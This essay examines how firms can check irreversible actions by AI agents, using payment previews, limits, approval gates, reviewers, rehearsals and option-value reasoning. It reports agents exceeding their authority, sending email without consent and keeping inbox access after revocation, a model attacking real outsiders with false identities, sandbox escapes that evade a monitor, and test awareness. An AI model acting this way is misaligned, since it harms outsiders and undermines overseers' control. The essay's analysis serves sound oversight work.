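If each recipient forwards the email to r new people on average, a trial of 5,000 emails reaches 6,250 people when r = 0.2, which is still small, and 25,000 when r = 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the message keeps spreading until nobody new is left to reach. Few people would forward an email with a broken link to a sale, but many would forward one announcing by mistake that everything is free. The most harmful errors are often the ones people most want to share, so r from past mailings is a poor guide to r for a bad mistake.

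A partial mailing is also unsuitable when everyone needs the message at the same time. A listed company that sends its results to 1% of its shareholders a day early gives them an unfair chance to trade, and US securities rules generally forbid this. A city can't test a flood warning on one street in a hundred first, because the delay could endanger people on the other streets.

Ordinary email can have a short cancellation window. Gmail lets users take back a message for up to 30 seconds after pressing "send", which is long enough if they notice immediately that an attachment is missing. But if errors take 20 minutes to surface on average, users would catch only about 2.5% of them in time.

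### Hawaii's false missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to take shelter immediately and the words "this is not a drill". No AI was involved. The Federal Communications Commission investigated and reported that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had been running an unannounced drill, which an employee mistook for a real attack.

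The agency sent the alert at 8:07. Within about six minutes it had stopped the system from repeating the message. This kept the alert from people who switched on their phones later, but didn't correct it for those who had already read it. At 8:20 the agency announced on Twitter and Facebook that there was no threat. The correction didn't reach people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

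So for most of that time the agency knew the alert was false, but it had no retraction message prepared. Staff had to write one, and they contacted federal officials about using the alert system to send it. The false warning had gone straight to people's phones, but the first public correction reached only people who saw it on social media or heard about it from someone who had.

An hour-long cancellation window would have been useless for a missile alert, since a missile from North Korea would arrive in about 20 minutes. But the agency could have prepared a correction in advance. A firm whose AI agent writes to half a million people can do the same at almost no cost.

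The correction did not immediately calm everyone. In *This Is Not a Drill* (2020), the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied more than a million tweets by people in Hawaii. They found that expressions of anxiety rose during the alert and that some groups of users took a day or two to settle down. Tweets are a rough measure of how people feel, and people who tweet are not typical of the population. Still, a false missile alert is about as easy to correct as any message can be, because everybody can soon see that nothing has happened.

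### What a correction leaves behind

People often keep using information after learning that it is false. In an experiment published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often if the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

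Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 such studies with over 6,500 participants in a 2020 meta-analysis. Corrections did not completely remove the effect of the false information, but the remaining effect was small on average. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error. They worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the false claim several times or from a source they trusted.

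These results are fairly encouraging for a firm whose agent has sent out a wrong price or date. The firm can write to the same people itself, quickly, and explain what happened. But participants in an experiment have to read the correction, while customers don't. If 60% of the people who read the first email open the second, and the second convinces 80% of those, then only

0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

of the misled readers end up with the right information.

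A correction also doesn't reverse what people did because they believed the original message. A shareholder who sold shares because of a false profit warning doesn't get them back by learning the truth an hour later.

### Assistants that send email without asking

In 2026 AI assistants could send email without a person confirming each message. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database that separates "incidents", in which an AI system has caused harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The entries are AI-generated summaries of press reports, so they are more useful for finding cases than for confirming details.

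The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* warns about a setting that lets Claude send, answer and forward Gmail messages without confirmation. It mentions no case in which this has gone wrong. A user who switches the setting on has agreed in advance to let Claude send emails, but has not approved any particular one.

The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* reports that Instinct, an assistant from Spear Street Technology, sent emails without its users' consent during private testing in San Francisco. It also continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access. The OECD still lists this as a hazard because nobody had documented any resulting harm. It lists Lobstar Wilde's transfer as an incident in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*.

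For somebody deciding whether to let an assistant send email, what this assistant did matters more than the OECD's label. Instinct's testers could not take back the emails, whether or not anyone was hurt. Revoking the assistant's access was the obvious way to prevent more, but it reportedly did not keep the assistant out of their inboxes.

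## Checking an action that has not yet happened

After an AI assistant sends an email, revoking its access can at best prevent the next one. To stop an irreversible action, someone has to judge it before it takes effect. The reviewer can examine the exact action, the agent's stated reasons, the predicted effects and the agent's track record.

Suppose a bicycle maker lets an AI agent buy its aluminium. The agent proposes sending $2 million to a supplier through Fedwire, where the payment would be final. The supplier has offered a year's metal at that price if the firm pays in advance, while buying the same metal month by month would cost about $2.2 million. The payment would reduce the firm's bank balance from $2.9 million to $900,000. The agent has made 1,400 payments in the past year, the largest for $60,000, and staff had to correct three of them.

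The finance director can immediately check the amount and account number against the request, and can work out the new balance by subtraction. The saving of $200,000 is a forecast, because it depends on next year's prices and on the supplier delivering the metal. The record is long, but it contains no payment of this size and none made a year in advance. The director would learn more from the agent's past forecasts. If the agent predicted savings on twenty earlier contracts and the firm got them on nineteen, the director has some reason to trust the new forecast.

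An agent's stated reasons for an action need more careful checking, because they may leave out the reason that decided it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also weigh up whether to make a payment without writing down its reasoning.

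The director can still check whether the stated reasons are true, by confirming that the supplier made the offer and looking up how much aluminium the factory used last year. If the reasons are true, they support the payment even if they aren't why the agent proposed it. But checking them won't reveal a problem that the agent left out, such as an emailed instruction to hurry.

### What a preview and a limit prove

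A preview shows what a tool call would do before it runs, but it is useful only if it shows the effects in terms the reviewer understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short command can be hard to judge if it runs a script, because approving the command also approves whatever is in the script.

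A request to "run the March payments" would be just as uninformative. The finance director needs to see that the firm will send a single one-time transfer of $2,000,000 to a particular account, and that nobody can recall it. The payment software should generate this preview from the request it is about to send, not from the agent's summary. A summary by Lobstar Wilde would have repeated its mistake, but a preview from the wallet would have shown 52 million tokens.

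The software also has to tie the approval to that exact request. If the agent changes a digit of the account number after the director has approved the payment, the approval should lapse.

With these precautions, the preview proves the amount, the receiving account and the scope of the payment. Somebody still has to confirm that the account belongs to the supplier, and the preview can't show whether buying a year's aluminium is wise.

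A fixed limit works without anyone having to review the agent's payments. If the bank blocks the agent from sending more than $50,000 a day, the $2 million payment can't go out on the agent's authority. The agent can then lose the firm at most $50,000 a day, even if it is wrong about everything. A monthly limit caps the total if the losses continue for many days.

The bank would block a $2 million payment whether it was good or fraudulent, and it would let a foolish payment of $49,000 through. A list of approved recipients has a similar weakness, because it can block payments to strangers but would still allow one to a genuine supplier who is about to go bankrupt.

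### A gate and an instruction to ask

The firm wants the finance director to decide on any payment above its limit. It can set up an approval gate, so that the bank releases the money only after the director logs in and confirms the payment. Or it can instruct the agent to ask the director first, but the agent could still pay without asking, so the firm relies on it to remember the rule, recognise when the rule applies and obey it.

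Summer Yue had only told her agent "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Nothing in the mail system required her consent.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority when no gate stops them, using 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases. In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it read an online forum, but does not authorise it to post there in the user's name. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then told the user the correct fix.

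Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The user was always available to answer questions, and the agents could complete every task without overstepping.

More reasoning made almost no difference: agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a successful result did not show that an agent had behaved well. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when faced with planted malicious instructions (17.6%), which means a firm that guards only against attackers would miss much of the problem.

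The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, framework, effort and subject. Asking may help, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. An agent can also ask about one thing and overstep in another. The bicycle firm's agent, for example, might ask which delivery date the director prefers and then pay without asking.

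Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already exceeded their authority, so these figures don't mean that agents do so in a fifth of everyday tasks. They also counted only the violations they had defined beforehand, which could make the rate too low.

A clearer rule helps with part of the problem. "Ask the finance director before paying more than $50,000" leaves little room for doubt about a payment of $2 million. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three models given explicit written rules about when to ask decided correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. But the paper warns that tests in which a model judges a proposed action may overstate how carefully agents behave when they act.

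AISI's researchers found a large gap between what a model said about an attack and what it did. They were studying Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had attacked outsiders during a test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

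The explicit prohibition made a big difference, but a failure rate of 12% is far too high for a rule that protects $2 million. The exercise was about hacking, and agents that buy aluminium may behave better. Still, the firm can't assume that an agent that answers questions about a rule correctly will follow it while trying to finish a job.

The gate is safer than an instruction because it works even if the agent forgets or ignores the rule, provided that the agent can't open it. The agent at PocketOS found an access key in an unrelated file. If the purchasing agent can read a document containing the finance director's login details, it can open the gate, and the firm is again relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

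### How carefully people read approval requests

A gate gives a person the chance to refuse an action, but the person may approve it without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad.

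A better test is how often people stop a request they ought to refuse. According to the blog Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse as the session went on.

Anthropic used these results to justify making its automatic mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But other researchers have found similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those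 who didn't, so awareness of the danger apparently isn't enough to make people check every action closely. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Better code might explain some of the rise, but approval of code written by people fell over the same period, and Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain the pattern better than justified trust alone.

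Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

People do reject an agent's proposals when they read them. Hyrax notes that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but approve nearly all its individual requests. Plans arrive less often than these requests and describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

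The finance director should therefore receive the $2 million payment as a rare request with its reasons attached, rather than as one of dozens of payments to approve that afternoon. The firm can arrange this by letting routine payments within a fixed limit go through without the director's approval. A very large amount probably attracts more attention than a dangerous programming command would. But if the fraud is in the account number, even an alert director will see only digits that look like any other account number.

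### Two reviewers who share a mistake

If one person might miss a problem, the firm can ask a second person to check. Suppose each of them misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects them both, such as a convincing forged letter. These payments, 5% of all the bad ones, always get past both reviewers. Each reviewer also misses another 5% for reasons of their own, and these misses seldom coincide. Together the two reviewers miss

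0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5%. A third independent reviewer would have reduced the 1% to 0.1%, but no number of reviewers with the shared weakness can bring the rate below 5%.

Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the results of an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

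AI reviewers may share more errors than human reviewers do, because companies train them on similar text in similar ways. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. The study didn't test payment reviews, and the 60% figure doesn't measure how many missed frauds two reviewers would have in common. But the results do mean that a firm can't assume its reviewers err independently just because it bought them from two companies.

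Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar shared error when they asked models whether the attack's target was a real person. Every model they included gave some invalid reason for thinking he was simulated, and all the invalid reasons they identified supported that false conclusion. One common reason was that his project contained a file meant for AI coding tools, although plenty of human programmers use such tools. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often suspected that the setting was simulated.

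The agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A second AI reviewer that reads the purchasing agent's argument for paying $2 million may likewise accept the argument and any mistakes in it.

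The firm could hide the argument and show the reviewer only the agent's actions, but that creates another weakness. In a simulated test that 凤凰网科技 describes, models tried to get out of a weakly protected isolated environment while a monitor watched their actions and ignored their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. In the attempts it carried out, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off, so the result is weak evidence of how often the released model would attempt this.

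Giving reviewers different evidence is likely to help more than adding another copy of the same reviewer. For the aluminium payment, one AI reviewer could check the agent's argument, while another sees only the supplier's offer and the factory's records and works out how much metal the firm should buy. A forged offer may still fool both, so an employee could add a check that doesn't depend on the offer by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had.

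### Rehearsing the payment

The firm could also have the agent rehearse the payment in an isolated copy of the firm's systems. Building such copies by hand takes a lot of work, especially if the agent uses dozens of tools.

In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which used a language model to stand in for an agent's tools. If the agent asked to make a transfer, for example, the model wrote a plausible reply from the bank, and no money moved. Another model judged whether the agent had done something dangerous. The researchers tested agents with 36 high-stakes tools in 144 situations. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. By ToolEmu's own measure, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases.

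Current rehearsals apply the same idea to longer tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues used a version of Petri, a tool in which one AI model creates the setting and writes the results of another model's tool calls. They ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, with no real recipients, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less.

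Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary programs to imitate services such as email and shops in their 286 tasks. These programs follow fixed rules, which makes the results easier to reproduce, but somebody has to build each one. A language model can generate a reply to almost any request, including replies the real service would never give.

The bicycle firm could connect its agent to a pretend bank and a copy of its accounts to see whether the agent sends the money once or twice and records it correctly. The firm could also change the facts, for example by running the rehearsal 50 times with a forged letter that gives a new account number. If the agent pays the forger in six runs, the firm has found a weakness that no preview of the real payment could show. If the agent never pays the forger, the failure rate could still be about 6% by the rule of three, and this estimate applies only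 to forgeries like the one tested.

A rehearsal can't show whether the real supplier will deliver the metal, because a model plays the supplier in the rehearsal, and the metal counts as delivered if the model writes that it has arrived.

### When the agent recognises the rehearsal

The results are also less useful if the agent behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

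A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing a change in behavior. Anthropic examined models' internal activity for signs that they were treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. It found these signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

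An agent that suspects its situation is artificial may be less careful than usual, or more careful. If it thinks its bank is imaginary, it may make payments carelessly because nobody can lose money. If it thinks somebody is testing its honesty, it may take more care. Järviniemi and colleagues had both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be in a real setting. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

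Whether the agent recognised the rehearsal matters most when the rehearsal goes well. If the bicycle firm's agent pays a forger in the rehearsal, the firm has good reason to stop the real payment, even if the agent guessed that the bank was imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. But if the agent performs flawlessly in a rehearsal it recognised, that is much weaker evidence about the real payment.

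### When a test reaches real people

The firm can make a rehearsal harder for the agent to recognise by making it more realistic, for example by giving the agent access to the open internet, but the agent may then be able to do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes how this happened to the institute in July 2026.

AISI ran a simulated security challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off safety filters to find out how capable they were. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer.

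The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI discovered them only on the last day, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no live monitoring designed for this test. The maintainer, an outsider, was in effect the approval gate, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance.

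Anthropic had a similar problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 records found only three of the four incidents.

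Telling an agent that nothing is real can therefore make a faulty rehearsal more dangerous. If the bicycle firm copies its accounting system but forgets to remove the link to its bank, the agent may send the real $2 million while everyone thinks it is a rehearsal. The rehearsal should have no working bank login, and any account the agent could reach by mistake should hold very little money.

AISI paused its most dangerous security tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reports that it has tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work.

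### When the reviewer does not understand the plan

The aluminium purchase is fairly easy to follow, but suppose the agent has a more complicated reason for paying the $2 million. It plans to resell a third of the metal, use financial contracts to protect the firm against a fall in prices, and change the production schedule to match. The plan is 40 pages long, and the finance director can't tell whether it makes sense. The director can still use every check, but each leaves some question unanswered.

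| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The firm will send $2 million once, to this account | Whether the supplier owns the account, or the plan needs the payment |
| Fixed limit | The agent can't lose more than a set amount without permission | Whether a payment above or below the limit is sensible |
| Approval gate | The money stays put until the director agrees | Whether the director has read or understood the plan |
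| Second reviewer | Another reviewer with different evidence found no fault | Whether both overlooked the same fault |
| Rehearsal | The agent carries out the payment properly in the cases that the firm tried | Whether it behaves the same way with real money, or the real supplier delivers |
| The agent's record | It has handled similar payments well | Whether a new kind of plan will work |

Even if the director can't follow the whole plan, an employee can confirm the supplier's account by phone, and an accountant can check whether the firm could pay its wages with $900,000 left in the bank. Neither needs to know anything about the financial contracts. These checks can help the director make sure that the right supplier gets the right amount with the firm's permission, but they don't establish whether the firm should pay it. The payment could pass every check in the table and still be a mistake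 because the agent misjudged how much aluminium other manufacturers would buy.

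## Deciding whether to act, wait or refuse

Once the finance director has checked the aluminium payment as far as possible, they can approve it, turn it down or put off the decision. Waiting has a downside, and the director may learn nothing from it, even though it can look like the cautious choice.

Suppose the director rejects the 40-page plan and the supplier comes back with a simpler offer. The firm would pay $500,000 in advance for metal that would otherwise cost it $600,000 over the year. The supplier wants the whole sum at once, and the payment would be final. The director sees a 90% chance that the supplier delivers, which saves the firm $100,000, and a 10% chance that it goes bankrupt first, which costs the firm the whole $500,000. On average, paying now is worth

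0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $500,000 = $40,000.

Turning the offer down is worth nothing, so if the firm's only choices were to pay or refuse, it should pay. But the offer stands for another month, so the firm can also wait. Waiting that long would cost about $10,000, because the firm would have to buy a month's metal at the higher price.

### The value of keeping an option open

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before making an irreversible choice. According to Sunstein, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) uses the example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it next year, but they can't restore it after logging. If they will know more next year about what the forest is worth, logging now means they can't use that knowledge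 to decide. Arrow and Fisher argued for reducing the expected benefits of logging to account for this lost opportunity. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a numerical example of a similar case. Clearing a forest for farmland after a delay is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be ecologically valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Someone who had to choose at once between clearing the forest and preserving it forever would clear it, because clearing has the higher average value. Someone who can wait does better than with either choice, by keeping the forest if it is valuable and clearing it if it is not.

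Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that spends money it can't recover gives up the chance to wait for better information, and they argued that it should count this loss as part of the investment's cost. Bernanke (1980) had already argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should go ahead only when delay would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth.

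Suppose the aluminium supplier is about to publish its annual accounts, and they will show beyond doubt whether it can deliver. The firm then pays a healthy supplier and refuses a failing one, so waiting is worth

0.9 × $100,000 − $10,000 = $80,000.

That is $40,000 more than paying now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the two traditions measure slightly different things. Arrow, Fisher and Henry measure how much learning is worth to someone who has decided to wait, which is $50,000 here. Dixit and Pindyck measure what the firm gains by waiting after subtracting the cost of the delay, which is $40,000.

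If the supplier publishes nothing, the director faces the same odds a month later and has spent $10,000 on waiting. Waiting is then worth only $30,000, less than the value of paying straight away.

### What the director expects to learn

The firm could also use the month to have an accountant examine the supplier. Suppose such a review catches 80% of failing suppliers and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The firm then gains $100,000 in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and loses $500,000 in 2% (0.1 × 0.2). After the cost of waiting, the review is worth

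$81,000 − $10,000 − $10,000 = $61,000.

A poor review can be worse than none. If the accountant did no better than Anthropic's testers, catching 13.6% of failing suppliers, and never rejected a sound one, the $10,000 review would prevent only $6,800 of losses on average.

When no trial is possible, delay helps only if evidence will come from somewhere else. It may come from a review, an outside event such as the publication of the accounts, or other people's experience, such as a delivery that another customer of the same supplier is due next week. The OECD notes that nobody gains from delay if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. Before putting off the payment, the director should therefore be able to name what the firm expects to learn, by what date, and which answer would lead it to refuse.

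There is little evidence on how much the option to wait is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing a year early was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay. These studies don't give a usable rule of thumb for an agent's payments, so a firm has to work out each case from its own estimates.

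### A stricter rule for catastrophic losses

Those estimates may be poor. The director's 10% is a guess, and whether paying now gains or loses money on average depends on it. Paying now gains the firm an average of $70,000 if the true chance of bankruptcy is 5%, but loses it $80,000 if the chance is 30%. The break-even point is one in six, and few people could say with confidence whether an unfamiliar supplier's risk is above or below that.

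An average also leaves out whether the firm would survive the loss. If the firm accepted twenty offers like this one, it would have about a 12% chance of avoiding a supplier's bankruptcy, and a single bankruptcy might close the firm.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as the director pays $10,000 for a month's delay. When the outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for this stricter principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money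 now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign the outcome a probability.

With AI agents, the strongest reason to refuse an action without calculating its risk is that the probability of harm may be unknown, since agents can propose things nobody has done before. Suppose an agent at a biology company finds a way to make a virus spread more easily, and proposes publishing the method because vaccine researchers could use it. Nobody knows how likely misuse is, and the worst case is an epidemic. Showing the method only to a few vetted laboratories for a year would slow the vaccine work somewhat, but if those laboratories keep it to themselves, the company can still publish next year. It therefore makes sense to refuse publication now, even though the risk can't be calculated.

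### When doing nothing is also final

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to strict precaution. In its strongest form, the precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. But every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all and is, in Sunstein's words, "literally paralyzing".

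Both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Judge Richard Posner argued for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. In his view, modest cuts now create an option to slow the warming later at a lower cost. But Sunstein points out that governments and companies can't recover the money they spend on cuts either, and that a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on different irreversible risks. He compares the permanent losses on both sides and still concludes that the threatened losses from warming justify the investment.

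Waiting for approval can also cause an irreversible loss, sometimes within minutes. An agent might coordinate transplants for a hospital that has half an hour to accept a donated liver. Nobody can undo a transplant, and the surgeon who should approve it is in the middle of an operation. If the agent has to refuse every irreversible action that the surgeon hasn't approved, the liver goes elsewhere, and the patient may die before another becomes available.

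Sunstein's objection defeats a rule of never acting when in doubt, but it weakens a rule that compares the worst results of acting and of not acting less. For the virus, the worst result of acting is an epidemic and the worst result of waiting is most likely a year's delay, so caution is clearly better. For the liver, the patient could die either way, so the hospital has to rely on probabilities, however rough.

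The aluminium offer falls in between, because the supplier might withdraw it during the month. If the chance that it is still open when the accounts appear is q, waiting is worth

q × $90,000 − $10,000,

which beats paying now only if q is above about 56%. A director who thinks the supplier is likely to sell the metal to someone else should pay now or refuse, even though the accounts would have settled the question.

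### One optimist among ten

The director can be sure that nobody else will make the firm's payment, but several people may each be able to release dangerous information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes release too likely even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten laboratories have each discovered the method for spreading the virus, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory considers the question carefully and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding in favour. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

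1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With twenty laboratories, the probability would be 64%. When nine of ten laboratories decide correctly, they have no influence on the result, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which bidders estimate an item's value, and the one who overestimates it most wins and pays too much. One of their historical examples is the landowner Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to remind him of home and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

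People can reduce the danger without talking to each other, by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. In one version of the model, these estimates contain random errors, and projects are as likely to be good as bad. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If four people can act, each should go ahead only when their estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. The standard deviation is rarely known in real decisions, but anyone who finds that others could have acted and chose not to has a reason to doubt their own optimism.

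A firm can create the same problem internally. If ten of its agents can read a confidential file and each can decide on its own whether to show it to a client, the firm may face the 40% risk instead of the 5%. Removing access for nine of them brings the risk back to 5%. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, which makes them poor reviewers of each other but in this case would also bring the risk down towards 5%.

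Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, takes that record as a reason to welcome unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that some excess of it did good. Even if human dissidents have done more good than harm, their record is a weak argument for letting a firm's agents leak files on their own judgement. Ellsberg knew he risked prosecution and was prosecuted, but when an agent is wrong, other people face the consequences.

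### Votes and vetoes

The ten laboratories could agree that none will publish without the support of at least one other. The chance that two or more wrongly favour publication is about 9%, compared with 40% for at least one. If they required a majority, the chance would fall to roughly one in 360,000, provided that their errors were independent. Biologists made a joint decision of this kind in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the following February, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. The biologists knew who their colleagues were, but laboratories that keep a discovery secret may not know about each other, and they can't consult widely without spreading the information they are worried about.

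Giving everyone a veto would make a harmful publication even less likely, but it would also let one mistaken person block a good one. If publication would do good and each of the ten has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support.

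Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose the bicycle maker has three accountants examine the supplier, each as good as the one before. They make mistakes independently, work during the same month and charge nothing extra. The table gives the average value of each rule for the original loss and for a loss ten times as large, which might occur if the missing metal stopped the factory.

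| Rule | Possible loss of $500,000 | Possible loss of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | $40,000 | −$410,000 |
| Refuse now | $0 | $0 |
| One accountant decides | $61,000 | −$29,000 |
| Majority of three | $72,000 | $25,000 |
| Any of three can veto | $55,000 | $52,000 |

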